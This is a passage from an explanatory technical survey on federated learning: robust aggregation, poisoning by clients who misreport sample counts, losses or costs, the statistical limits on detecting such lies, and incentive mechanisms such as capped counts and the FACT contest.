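$$\phi(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } r \le \tau \\ \tau^2/2 & \text{if } r > \tau \end{cases}$$

In practice, the server repeats the centred-clipping step but gives zero weight to any update outside the radius. Starting from 1.0 with a radius of 0.5, the five-hospital example moves to 1.04 and eventually settles at 1.05, the honest average, whereas centred clipping settled at 0.925. The server sets the radius using the median update, the typical deviation from it, and an estimate of the share of bad clients.

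The new rule held up far better in the MNIST tests. As the share of sorted images rose from 50% to 70%, its lowest accuracy across the six attacks fell only from 93.4% to 92.1%. On CIFAR-10, with four bad clients out of 25, its lowest accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 53.3% for the next-best rule, the geometric median. Wang and colleagues also found that the rule lost little accuracy when the server assumed the largest number of bad clients the rule could tolerate. Their theory still predicts a larger worst-case error under that assumption, in line with the results of Chen, Zhang and Huang.

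The new rule's advantage is mainly against attacks that use large updates. With seven bad clients out of 20 on MNIST, centred clipping did slightly better against an attack that kept its updates close to the honest ones, by 94.3% to 91.5%. Wang and colleagues also prove the same constant $\kappa$ for both rules. Because the new rule's cut-off is sharp, an honest hospital outside the radius has no influence in that step.

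### Updates that stay inside the accepted range

An attacker can avoid rejection by sending an update close to the others. If the fifth hospital had sent 0.6 instead of −20, the truncated-quadratic rule would have accepted it, and the result would have been 0.96 instead of 1.05. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it every round.

Malkani tested an attack whose updates stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. On the heart-disease data, the accuracy of the worst-served honest hospital fell by 0.3 points under the plain average, which includes no defence. It fell by 9.5 points under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median, so both defences left that hospital worse off than no defence. Averaged over all hospitals, this was the mildest attack tested, so a server that monitored only overall accuracy could have missed the harm.

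Attackers can do much more damage if they tailor their updates to the defence in use. In simulations with 1,000 clients, the attack in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) raised the error rate on MNIST to 38% with the median as the defence and 88% with the geometric median. Under six earlier attacks, the error rate with either defence was about 5% or less. Two newer defences, FLAME and RoseAgg, kept the error rate below 2% against the new attack. On CIFAR-10, they kept it to 18% and 20%, while it reached 84% with the median.

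Zhao and colleagues did not test the truncated-quadratic rule, and the six attacks that Wang and colleagues used against it all come from earlier work. Its strong results are therefore little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the rule and adapts to it. Such gaps are common in the field. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) find in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that studies differ in their datasets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and measures of success, which makes it hard to compare defences or judge how they would work in practice. Dang and colleagues recommend that each test vary the number of attackers, how often they take part and how much clients' data differ, and report results for individual clients as well as overall accuracy.

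## Why are false reports harder to detect?

A server can compare a client's update with other clients' updates or test it on data. It can't check a client's reported private cost in these ways, because costs differ even among honest clients and the update doesn't reveal them. Costs are the hardest reports to check. A false sample count or a false claim to have trained leaves some evidence, while a carefully built malicious update may leave very little.

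### What the server can compare

A server with its own X-rays can test updates on them, as in Zeno, and one without may be able to generate synthetic data instead. In SafeFL, a method from *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server generates this data from the shared models of past rounds and uses it to identify malicious clients. Detection improved as the server used more past models, then levelled off at about 25 models.

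The server can't use a similar check on a claim that each X-ray costs 4 to prepare. It has no calculation to run, and other hospitals' costs are a poor guide because a small hospital may really pay more. Some burdens on clients are not financial. *JSAM* (2026) deals with clients' sensitivity to losing privacy, which the server does not know and has to ask about. An auditor could inspect a hospital's electricity bills but would have no comparable record of how much the hospital minds a privacy risk.

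### When no test can work

In the model that Bornstein and colleagues use, a client training alone weighs the benefit of more data against its cost. With a cost of $c$ per sample, its best amount of data is

$$m^* = \sqrt{K/c}$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on the training task. Take $K = 10{,}000$. Client A has a true cost of 4, so it would use 50 samples. Client B has a true cost of 1 and would use 100, but it claims a cost of 4 and uses 50. Both train honestly, and their data is IID.

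Each client sends the server a stated cost of 4, a count of 50 and a genuine update from 50 samples. The two updates differ because the records differ, but either could equally well have come from the other client. Client B has contributed "what looks like an optimum from the server's view", as Bornstein and colleagues put it, at half the expense.

Bornstein and colleagues do not go on to prove that detection is impossible. That step is an inference from a general result in statistics, which Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, state as follows. Let $P$ be the distribution of everything the server sees from an honest client, and $Q$ the distribution of what it sees from a liar. For any test,

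$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the test flags an honest client, and $\beta$ is the probability that it fails to flag a client that reports falsely. The last term is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.9, the two error rates could sum to as little as 0.1. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) concludes more generally that every test risks one of the two errors unless the distributions have almost no overlap.

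For clients A and B the distance is zero, so the error rates add up to at least 1. A test that caught 30% of clients like B would also accuse at least 30% of clients like A. The server could do as well by accusing 30% of clients at random.

More rounds would not help. Repetition can sometimes make a hard test easy. In an example from Larsson and colleagues, one source always returns the same unknown number between 0 and 1, while another draws a new number each time. It is impossible to tell the sources apart from one number, but easy from two. Repetition helps there because the sources behave differently over time, whereas client B can claim 4 and train on 50 samples in every round, just as client A does.

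Knowing the typical costs in a field would help the server only a little. Suppose it knows that 10 of 100 hospitals have a cost of 4, but 40 report that cost. At least 30 of those reports must be false, but the server can't tell which. If it cut the pay of all 40 hospitals, it would also punish any honest ones.

The argument holds only if the server has no outside evidence, such as receipts, and client B behaves exactly as a client with a cost of 4 would. If B claimed a cost of 4 but trained on only ten samples, the mismatch would expose it to a server that knew the real count. Bornstein and colleagues' formulas assume that count is known.

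### How much evidence each lie leaves

Economists have studied cases where checking is possible but imperfect. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) describes "probabilistic verification", in which the chance of catching a lie depends on both the truth and the false claim. The table applies that idea to federated learning. Its ranking is inferred from separate studies because none compared all four lies.

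| False report | Evidence it leaves | What can hide the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A higher cost than the true one | None, if the client acts as a client with that cost would | Nothing needs hiding |
| A faster computer than the true one | Late updates | Ordinary delays |
| A larger sample count than the true one | Noisier updates, and often fewer training steps | Differences between clients' data; extra passes over the same records |
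| Training that never took place | An update that does not improve the model as training would | A fake that imitates an honest update |

**Computing speed.** If a server knows how much calculation a task needs, it can work out how long a client should take. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) divides the amount of calculation by the client's reported computing resources and adds a fixed overhead. A client that claims 100 units per second should finish a 600-unit task in six seconds plus overhead. If its true speed is 20 units per second, it would need 30 seconds plus overhead.

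Claiming to be slower is easier than claiming to be faster, because a fast client only has to wait. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* notes that in some models of job scheduling, agents can claim to be slower than they are but never faster. Overstating a cost resembles claiming to be slow, since in both cases the client only has to do less than it could.

Madabushi and colleagues combined the timing check with a search for unusual updates, which might show that a client had added the wrong amount of privacy noise. They tested the method on 100 clients, ten of them liars. With IID data, it removed all ten liars and no honest clients at every setting tried. With non-IID data on handwritten digits, the most lenient setting missed an average of 1.6 liars, while the strictest caught them all but also removed 3.8 honest clients. With non-IID income data, the strictest setting removed ten honest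 clients.

**Sample counts.** An average over few records is noisier than an average over many. If a client computes its gradient from $n$ records drawn from the common distribution, the expected squared distance from the true gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - \nabla F \rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients of single records vary. A client that claims 2,500 records but uses 100 should therefore show 25 times the expected variance, or five times the typical distance. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, use the same relationship to decide how far from the others an honest update may plausibly lie. A distant update from a client with many records is suspicious, but one from a client with few records may be honest.

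Those figures come from Shi and colleagues' experiment on false sample counts, which used IID data, so the extra noise should have been present. None of the four defences they tried compares an update's noise with the sample count its sender claims, so those defences' failure does not show that such a check would fail.

For a rough calculation, suppose the server measures a single parameter, the noise follows a normal distribution, and the server knows both the true gradient and $\sigma^2$. If it accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest client, it misses about 30% of clients that claim to have 25 times as much data as they really do. With ten independent measurements, it misses about 4 in 100,000. Repetition helps less if the client trains on the same 100 images each time, because many of the errors then repeat.

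Non-IID data can hide the difference almost completely. Suppose the noise variance is 1 for an honest client with 2,500 records and 25 for a client that reports 2,500 but has only 100, while real differences between clients add a variance of 100 to both. The totals are 101 and 125, so the false reporter's variance is only 1.24 times the honest client's instead of 25 times. Extra rounds do little to separate them, because a client with unusual data, such as a children's hospital, still has unusual data in the next round. The server could compare each client with its own earlier updates, but the shared model changes between rounds, and the effect of unusual data changes with it.

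The general result on testing leads to the same conclusion. When honest clients vary, the server has to distinguish a range of honest distributions from a range of dishonest ones. Larsson and colleagues show that the best test's error then depends roughly on how close a mixture of honest distributions can come to a mixture of dishonest ones. A liar can imitate a wider range of behaviour when honest clients vary more.

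Researchers have also estimated counts directly from updates. In *Whispers of Data*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) have the server train simulated clients on its own data, doubling or halving the amount until the size of their gradients matches the real client's. They present this as a privacy attack, the first step in working out which labels a client holds. A server that can check a count this way can also learn things the client may want to keep private.

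*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of training steps instead. With batches of 50, one pass through 2,500 images takes 50 steps, but one pass through 100 takes two. The paper's method, FedDua, estimates the number of steps by dividing the total change in the model by the learning rate and the average gradient. Successive steps point in different directions, so the method also needs a correction factor.

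The client itself computes that factor and sends it with the gradient. The server then compares the factor with a range it calculated in advance. Wu and colleagues tested a client that claimed three times its real data, but not one that also falsified the factor to match. A client with 100 images could instead go through them 25 times and take all 50 steps.

A client that claims to have trained has to send an update, so the server can examine the supposed result. Returning the shared model unchanged is easy to notice, and random noise will not usually lower the loss on test data. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, looked for fakes in the statistics of the parameters. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe auditing methods that compare each client's past updates with the model's improvement, but they also describe fakes that imitate honest updates. Detecting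 false claims of work is therefore much like detecting malicious updates, and both are hard when the imitation is good.

### When most clients lie and the model looks healthy

Comparing reported costs, like comparing updates, works only if most clients are honest. If five hospitals have true costs of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and all but the first double their figures, the server receives 2, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The honest report of 2 is then the furthest from the median of 8.

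That could happen wherever every client gains by lying. Witt and colleagues argue that clients do gain by lying when rewards depend on self-reported data, bandwidth, accuracy, loss or cost, because a self-interested client does best by reporting the best possible outcome and skipping the resource-intensive training.

Researchers in distributed computing encountered this problem before federated learning existed. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues) distinguishes broken or malicious machines, called "Byzantine", from "rational" ones, which break the rules when they gain by it. *FairLedger* (2019), a protocol for banks and other financial institutions, allows for a limited number of Byzantine members and assumes that every other member may act rationally. Its designers therefore had to show that following the protocol is in rational members' interest,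 even when some members are Byzantine.

Model updates can have the same problem. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) describes a simple model in which clients estimate an average together, but each wants the result to fit its own data. Some gain by exaggerating what they send. When many clients all respond to one another's strategies, they exaggerate on average, and everyone's error rises. Taking the median of their messages would not recover the true average.

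A false report may also cause no visible damage to the model. If the other clients in the earlier example supply 900 samples, client B's lie reduces the total from 1,000 to 950, which raises the part of the training error that depends on the amount of data by about 5%. The server cannot measure this increase because it has no model trained with the missing 50 samples for comparison. If the lie only raises client B's pay, the model does not change at all.

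A good score also does not prove that clients are behaving well. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out that the server sees its own evaluation results but not the model's full value in use. Clients that aim to raise the score can do so while making the model less useful, although some forms of score inflation lower the shared model's loss.

### Where false reports are easier to handle

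Large exaggerations are often obvious. Shi and colleagues had their attackers claim the same amount of data as everyone else because a much larger claim would attract attention. The server could then ask for proof that the update came from that much data. A hospital that claimed to spend a million per X-ray would face similar scrutiny.

A server can also limit a report without knowing whether it is true. In the earlier example, hospital B's false count of 5,000 moved the shared value from 0.65 to about 0.48. With a cap of 1,000 on every count, the value would have fallen only to 0.6. A cap on one number takes little computation and is easy to understand, whereas an update can contain millions of numbers that are harmful only in combination. However, a cap also reduces the influence or pay of honest clients above the limit.

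Well-hidden poisoning is hard to detect for much the same reason as a well-chosen lie about costs. If an attacker sends only updates that an honest client with unusual data might have sent, the same limit on testing applies. *OPFL* (2026) acknowledges that a server that sees only the update has difficulty telling a deviation from honest work. It proposes repeating the client's calculation, but this does not show whether the client's data was harmless, so a hospital that trained correctly on falsely labelled scans would pass.

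The claim that false reports are harder to detect is therefore strongest for reports of costs and preferences. It is weaker for sample counts, especially when clients' data is similar, and weakest for reports of work done.

A server can also deter lies that it catches only some of the time. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) studies rules that catch a lie with some probability and then impose a fine. If a lie gains a client 50 and the server catches it one time in ten, a fine of more than 500 makes the lie unprofitable on average. A smaller chance of detection requires a larger fine, and no fine works if the chance is zero.

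When the server cannot detect that a client is lying about its costs, it can only discourage the lie by changing what the client gains from the report. The second-lowest-bid auction and the FACT mechanism of Bornstein and colleagues both do this, without identifying who lied.

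## What happens when clients misstate their sample count or loss?

Federated averaging weights each client's update by its reported sample count, so a client that overstates its count gains influence over the shared model, and a large enough exaggeration gives it control. In 2020, Portnoy and colleagues found that a single attacker claiming 10 million samples could defeat even the median and the trimmed mean if the server weighted updates by the reported counts.

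Suppose ten hospitals train a model together. Nine have 100 records each, and the tenth claims 10,000, which gives it 92% of the total weight. Since that is more than half, the weighted median is always the tenth hospital's value. A trimmed mean that drops 10% of the weight from each end can fail in the same way. If the tenth hospital sends the highest value, the server drops the other nine, which hold only 8% of the weight, and averages only what the tenth hospital sent.

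The server could ignore the sample counts, but in Portnoy and colleagues' tests this lowered accuracy even when every client was honest. Accuracy fell most when the server combined the updates by taking their median. A few clients held much of the data, so the median was often far from the average weighted by sample count.

### Capping the reported counts

Portnoy and colleagues propose keeping the counts but lowering any count above a cap, $U$, to that cap. The server chooses the cap from two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, is its estimate of the largest share of clients that could be Byzantine. The second, $\alpha^*$, is the largest share of the total weight that those clients may hold. With a weighted median, $\alpha^*$ must be below one half.

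Since the server does not know which clients are lying, it assumes the worst case, in which they are the ones with the largest counts. The share of the weight that those clients hold is the maximal weight proportion:

$$\mathrm{mwp}(N,\alpha)=\frac{\text{sum of the largest } \alpha K \text{ counts}}{\text{sum of all } K \text{ counts}}$$

Here $N$ is the list of reported counts and $K$ is the number of clients. The server then picks the highest cap that keeps this share within the limit:

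$$U^*=\max\{\,U : \mathrm{mwp}(\mathrm{trunc}(N,U),\alpha)\le \alpha^*\,\}$$

where $\mathrm{trunc}(N,U)$ is the same list with every count above $U$ replaced by $U$. Portnoy and colleagues show that no other adjustment that respects the limit changes the counts by a smaller total amount.

In the ten-hospital example, let $\alpha$ be 10%, or one hospital, and $\alpha^*$ be 40%. The cap $U$ must satisfy $U/(900+U)\le 0.4$, so the largest allowed cap is 600. This cap lowers the tenth hospital's weight from 92% to 40%, which is still four times what it should be if the hospital really has 100 records.

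An honest hospital with 10,000 records would get the same cap. It could still train on all of them, which Portnoy and colleagues say works better in practice than discarding the excess. But each of its records would count only 6% as much as a record at the other hospitals.

The cap also depends heavily on the server's guess about the number of liars. In the table, $\alpha^*$ stays at 40% while the number of hospitals claiming 10,000 records varies. The rest of the ten hospitals report 100.

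| Hospitals claiming 10,000 | Server's estimate, $\alpha$ | Cap | Combined weight of the liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 600 | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 433 | 32% |
| 2 | 20% | 266 | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 1,600 | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | None | 98% |

If three hospitals lie but the server estimates only one liar, it sets no cap, because no single hospital holds more than a third of the weight. Overestimating does less harm, but it lowers the cap for honest hospitals too. If the server has no good estimate, Portnoy and colleagues suggest plotting the cap against $\alpha$ and choosing a compromise.

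They tested the rule on two tasks. In one, each client held one speaker's lines from Shakespeare's plays, and the model predicted the next character of text. In the other, 100 clients held very unequal shares of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Either one attacker claimed to hold 10 million samples, or 10% of the clients claimed to hold 1 million each. On MNIST, either claim gave the attackers more than 99% of the weight.

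The attackers also sent harmful updates. On both tasks they returned the server's model with its signs reversed, and in a separate MNIST test they trained on wrong labels, replacing each digit $y$ with $9-y$. The experiments therefore measure how much a false count can amplify a malicious update, but not the harm from a false count alone.

Under attack, accuracy fell below random guessing when the server used the raw counts, even with the median and the trimmed mean. When the server capped the counts so that no 10% of clients ($\alpha$) could hold more than 50% of the weight ($\alpha^*$), both rules did almost as well as they had without an attack. The cap protected a plain average less well, because attackers making up 10% of the clients could still hold up to half of the weight. The average did somewhat worse than if the server had ignored the counts. With no attackers, capping the counts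 gave about the same accuracy as using them in full.

Portnoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which clients held very different amounts of data. They point out that the server could ignore the sample counts if the amounts were similar.

A server with millions of clients can work out the cap from a random sample of counts. Portnoy and colleagues prove that the limit still holds with high probability if the server leaves a margin for sampling error. However, the server must see individual counts, so it cannot apply the rule in this form under secure aggregation, which reveals only their total.

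### Small clients that claim to be average

Attackers can benefit from exaggerating their sample counts even when the false counts are inconspicuous. *UA-FedRec* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2022) attacked a news recommendation model with counts that stayed within the normal spread between clients, and found that these moderate exaggerations made the malicious updates more harmful.

In 2021, Shi and colleagues tested what they called the weight attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Clients with 100 images claimed to have the usual 2,500, so a cap on reported sample counts would have changed nothing.

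The damage depended on the number of liars and the defence. With 30% liars, accuracy was about 52% under the median and Zeno, which tests updates on the server's own data. It was lower under Multi-Krum and FABA, which discards the updates furthest from the average. With 50% liars, training failed to converge under Multi-Krum and FABA, and accuracy was about 20%. Accuracy under the median and Zeno was still within about 10 points of the result without attackers.

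Shi and colleagues also compared the weight attack with two standard attacks: training on wrong labels and multiplying the local model by −4. With 40% of clients attacking and the same two defences, Multi-Krum and FABA, the weight attack lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while the standard attacks lowered it by only 2 to 5.

The false counts did not cause all of that 20-point drop, because the liars also had less data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, enough for 20 clients to have 2,500 each, but the twelve honest clients and eight liars used only 30,800 in total. A model trained on those images would probably have been less accurate even with truthful reports.

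In the tests of standard attacks, too, only the 12 honest clients sent useful updates, yet accuracy fell by at most 5 points. Missing data therefore probably explains no more than about 5 of the 20 points lost here, and the liars' poor updates probably explain most of the rest. Those updates may have been hard to exclude because a client with 100 images usually takes few training steps, so its model stays close to the one the server sent. Several such updates would resemble one another, and Krum-type rules favour updates with close neighbours.

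It is less clear how much the false counts themselves contributed. If the eight liars had reported 100 images each, a weighted average would have given them a combined 2.6% of the weight instead of 40%. But the standard forms of the median and Multi-Krum do not use counts, so they would have treated those eight clients the same way whatever counts they reported. A better test would keep the same clients and data and change only the reported counts.

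### Claiming three times the data

In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested what happens when a client overstates its sample count. The server picked 10 of 100 clients in each round, and one client reported three times as much data as it had. That client trained normally, and the comparison used the same method with the true counts, so the difference in accuracy came from the false report.

On CIFAR-10, the false reporting lowered accuracy by 2.58 percentage points with federated averaging and by 3.2 to 3.79 points with three related methods. Accuracy also fluctuated more during training.

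If ten clients have equal amounts of data, tripling one client's reported count raises its weight from 10% to 25%. With IID data, this would do little harm, because the average would be about as noisy as one over eight clients instead of ten. But Wu and colleagues gave their clients different mixtures of image types, so the extra weight also pulled the model towards one client's mixture.

Portnoy and colleagues' cap might not stop such a lie. In the ten-hospital example, a hospital with 100 records could claim 300 and stay well below the cap of 600. It would then hold 25% of the weight, within the 40% that the server was set to tolerate.

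Wu and colleagues' method, FedDua, replaces a suspicious count with the server's own estimate. This restored accuracy almost to its level with honest reports and added less than 10% to each client's computation. The server can also warn the client and exclude it if it keeps lying. But a client that also falsified its correction factor might still deceive the server.

### Stricter limits for clients that claim more data

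A server can also set a stricter limit on updates from clients that claim more data, because those updates should be less noisy. Zhao and colleagues' 2023 Huber-loss method does this.

The server looks for the point $s$ that minimises

$$\sum_i n_i\,\phi_i\big(\lVert s-x_i\rVert\big)$$

where $x_i$ is client $i$'s update and $\phi_i$ is the Huber loss. Each update pulls the result towards itself, and the pull grows with distance only up to a threshold:

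$$T_i=T_0+\frac{M}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

$T_0$ and $M$ are settings chosen by the server. A client that claims more data gets a smaller threshold, which partly offsets the greater weight that its count gives it. Its strongest possible pull is

$$n_iT_i=n_iT_0+M\sqrt{n_i}$$

In their test with unequal clients, Zhao and colleagues set $T_0$ to zero and $M$ to 2. A client's maximum influence then grows with the square root of its reported sample count, so it has to claim 100 times as much data to raise that maximum tenfold.

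In the ten-hospital example, each honest hospital can pull with a strength of at most 20, so all nine together can pull with at most 180. The hospital that claims 10,000 records can pull with a strength of 200, so it still outweighs the other nine. But it must claim more than 8,100 records to do so, while 901 would be enough to control a weighted median.

Those figures are calculated from the formula. Zhao and colleagues did not test false counts. Their experiment with clients of unequal size used true sample counts, and their proof assumes that attackers hold only a small share of the samples. When clients' data differ greatly, a large, honest client with unusual records could also exceed its small threshold.

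### Learning the weights from reported losses

A server could weight clients by something other than their sample counts, such as how well the model fits each client's data. But it would then depend on the losses that clients report.

FedLAW, the method in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, treats the weights as something to learn along with the model. It looks for the model and the weights that together give the lowest weighted loss. No client's weight may exceed a cap, and only a fixed number of clients may have any weight at all. Each round has four steps:

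1. The server sends out the current model, and the clients return their gradients.
2. The server makes a trial model using the current weights and sends that out too.
3. Each client reports its loss on the trial model and returns a new gradient.
4. The server updates the weights and uses them to make the real update to the model.

To update the weights, the server gives each client a score:

$$h_i=w_i+\eta\beta\,(g_i\cdot\tilde g)-\beta f_i$$

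Here $w_i$ is the client's current weight, $g_i$ is its gradient on the old model, $\tilde g$ is the weighted average of the gradients on the trial model, and $f_i$ is the loss the client reports. The constants $\eta$ and $\beta$ control how fast the model and the weights change. The product $g_i\cdot\tilde g$ is large and positive when the client's gradient points the same way as the average, and negative when it points the opposite way. The server keeps the clients with the highest scores, gives the others no weight, and adjusts the remaining weights so that they stay within the cap and sum to one.

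A client can therefore raise its score by reporting a lower loss. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and two hospitals start with equal weights. One is honest and has a product of 1 and a loss of 0.70. The other is an attacker that reverses its gradient, which gives it a product of −1. It would have to report a loss of 0.50 to match the honest hospital's score.

The paper tests this kind of false report on MNIST with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. The malicious clients reversed their gradients, added a little noise, and reported losses between the honest average and one standard deviation below it. The false reports delayed their removal by only a few rounds. Their average weight started at 0.5% and fell almost to zero by about round 22 when they reported the honest average, and by about round 28 when they reported one standard deviation below it.

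That delay could matter if the server stops adjusting the weights early. The paper's estimate of communication overhead allows for 20 rounds of weight adjustment, slightly fewer than it took for the malicious clients' weights to collapse.

The false losses in this test were also probably small. In a separate MNIST experiment with equally varied data and the same share of malicious clients, honest clients' expected losses differed from their average by only about 0.04. If the spread was similar here, one standard deviation was not much larger than that, so the lie could offset only a small part of the penalty for a reversed gradient. The paper leaves out larger lies because a server could filter them as outliers. That is reasonable when honest losses are close together, but less so when some hospitals have much harder cases than others.

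The test does not cover a client that sends a genuine update and lies only about its loss. By the formula, such a client raises its score without a penalty from the gradient term. The cap limits its gain. If the server expects 80 of 200 clients to be malicious, it can set the cap at 1/120, so no client gets more than about 0.83% of the weight, compared with an equal share of 0.5%. But only a fixed number of clients keep any weight, so a hospital that understates its loss could push out an honest one whose cases are harder to diagnose.

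FedLAW sometimes removes honest clients even when nobody has understated a loss. In an MNIST test where 10% of clients reversed their gradients and the data varied greatly, about 29% of the clients it identified as malicious were honest, and it missed about 14% of the malicious ones. It was still often more accurate than other defences. With 40% of clients reversing their gradients on MNIST, its accuracy was 3.6 points higher than the next-best method's.

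### Watching for sudden changes in loss

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, from January 2026, proposes a simpler check called FL-LTD. The server compares each client's reported loss, $\ell_t$, with the one it reported in the previous round:

$$\Delta_t=\frac{|\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}|}{\ell_{t-1}+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The server marks a client as suspicious if the change exceeds a high threshold, which might indicate an attack. It also marks a client as suspicious if the change is below a low threshold while the loss is still high, which might mean the client is not really training. Once a client's loss is low, the server ignores small changes, because honest training also slows down near the end.

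A suspicious client stays in training but gets less weight for a set number of rounds. This stops an attacker from lying in one round and regaining full influence in the next. If the server finds nothing suspicious during that time, the client returns to full weight.

In the paper's experiment, five clients with non-IID MNIST data trained for 20 rounds, and one of them manipulated the losses it reported. Final accuracy was 84% with FL-LTD and 41% with ordinary federated averaging.

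The false losses cannot explain the 41% accuracy, because ordinary federated averaging does not use reported losses. Something else must have lowered it, such as a harmful update from the same client or the way the data was divided. FL-LTD may have helped by reducing that client's weight, but the experiment does not show how much damage a false loss does. It also had only five clients, one of them lying, so it gives little idea of how often the server would penalise honest clients in a larger group.

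A client that lies consistently about its loss can easily pass the check. Suppose a hospital's true losses in three successive rounds are 2.00, 1.60 and 1.28, a fall of 20% each time. If it halves every figure, it reports 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64, which also fall by 20% each time, so the check would not expose the false reports. A client that does no training could also invent a series that falls by a plausible amount in each round.

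Honest clients may find the check harder to pass. If the other hospitals' updates suddenly make the shared model worse for children, the server could give less weight to a children's hospital that truthfully reports a jump in its loss, just when its data would be most useful. The hospital could avoid the penalty by reporting smoother losses, so even a well-meaning client can have a reason to lie.

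## Why would a client overstate its costs, and what makes it stop?

A client gains from overstating its costs if the server then expects less data from it or pays it more. Fines calculated from the client's stated cost do not remove this incentive. The usual remedy in economics is to make a client's payment depend on something other than its own statement. Auctions built this way protect the server from a client that lies alone, but not from many that lie at once. FACT, the mechanism of Bornstein and colleagues, uses a contest instead of an auction, and its guarantee of truthful reports depends on what clients believe about one another.

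### Why contributing nothing can pay

Bornstein and colleagues give each client a loss that adds its training error to its costs. For a client that trains alone on $m$ records, at a cost of $c$ per record, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{alone}}(m) = \frac{A}{m} + cm$$

where $A$ is the constant written $K$ in the earlier formula. More data reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest at $m = \sqrt{A/c}$. Suppose that $A$ is 100 and a hospital's cost is 0.01 per record. It does best with 100 records, where both terms equal 1 and the loss is 2.

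In a federation, the hospital also benefits from the other clients' data, $S$:

$$\ell_{\text{fed}}(m) = \frac{A}{m+S} + cm$$

If two other similar hospitals supply 200 records between them and the first hospital supplies its usual 100, its loss falls from 2 to 1.33. If it supplies nothing, its loss falls to 0.5, because it has no costs and its error term is only slightly higher than with full participation.

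In a federation, a client's best contribution is $\sqrt{A/c} - S$, or zero if that number is negative. The client adds only enough data to bring the total up to what it would have used alone. If the others supply 60 records, the hospital would add 40.

The other hospitals can make the same calculation. If all of them have a cost of 0.01, they stop adding data once the total reaches 100 records, which is what one hospital would have used alone. A hundred hospitals would stop at the same total. If their costs differ, the formula implies that only the hospital with the lowest cost contributes, because its preferred total is larger than any other hospital's. This agrees with Karimireddy and colleagues' result that most rational clients contribute nothing.

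### A penalty that depends on the stated cost

Bornstein and colleagues begin with a scheme for honest clients, which they call penalised federated learning. The server takes a client's stated cost, calculates the amount of data $m^*$ that the client would have used alone, and charges a penalty:

$$P(m) = \lambda\left(\frac{c - A/(m^*+S)^2}{2\lambda} + m^* - m\right)^2$$

The server chooses $\lambda$, which controls how harsh the penalty is. The fraction inside the brackets makes the penalty reach zero somewhat above $m^*$. Without that fraction, a client would still contribute fewer than $m^*$ records, because leaving out each record would save the client more in costs than it would lose in accuracy.

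The server can set $\lambda$ so that an honest client keeps anywhere from none to nearly all of the benefit of joining. The hospital's figures at the halfway setting are below, with small differences due to rounding.

| Records used | Error term | Data cost | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.81 | 2.31 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
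| 150 | 0.29 | 1.50 | 0.04 | 1.82 |

The hospital now does best with 100 records. It still incurs a penalty of 0.33, but its total of 1.67 is lower than the 2 it would have had alone, so the scheme is individually rational.

The hospital can exploit the server's reliance on it for $c$. If the hospital claims a cost of 0.04 per record, the server expects only 50 records. Supplying exactly 50 lowers the hospital's loss before penalties from 1.33 to 0.9, because each record actually costs it 0.01.

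The penalty also changes with the claim. For a client with a stated cost of 0.04, it reaches zero at about 92 records. According to the formulas, a hospital that claims 0.04 does best by supplying about 82 records, which exceeds the expected amount and almost eliminates the penalty. Its total is then 1.22, compared with 1.67 if it reports honestly. A larger lie would lower the total further, to about 0.99 if the hospital claimed 0.09 and supplied about 60 records.

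### How FACT works

FACT adds an entry fee and a contest. Before training, each client pays the server the amount that, by the server's calculation, it gains by joining instead of training alone. The server works out this gain after subtracting the penalty, so a higher penalty means a lower fee. Together the two always come to

$$\frac{A}{m} - \frac{A}{m+S}$$

The hospital with 100 records pays 0.67, which brings its loss from 1.33 back up to 2. The payment cancels the whole benefit of the other clients' data, so the hospital faces the same choice as if it were alone. If it used only 50 records, it would pay 1.6 and its loss would be 2.5, so it again does best with 100.

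After training, the server returns some of the money through a contest. It puts the clients into random groups of three and compares their stated costs. The client with the middle cost wins a prize, and the other two receive nothing. The server breaks ties at random. The prize is the sum of the other clients' calculated gains, multiplied by three and divided by the total number of clients.

In the three-hospital example, at the halfway setting, each hospital's gain after the penalty is 0.33. The prize is therefore 0.67, so the winner ends with a loss of 1.33 and the others with a loss of 2. No hospital does worse than it would have done alone, and the server doesn't need to add its own money.

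A client's prize does not depend on its own fee or data. It can affect only its chance of winning, which depends on the cost it states. Let $F(c)$ be the share of other clients with costs below $c$. To win, the client needs one of its two rivals to be below it and the other above it. Either rival can be the lower one, so the chance is

$$2F(c)\,\big(1 - F(c)\big)$$

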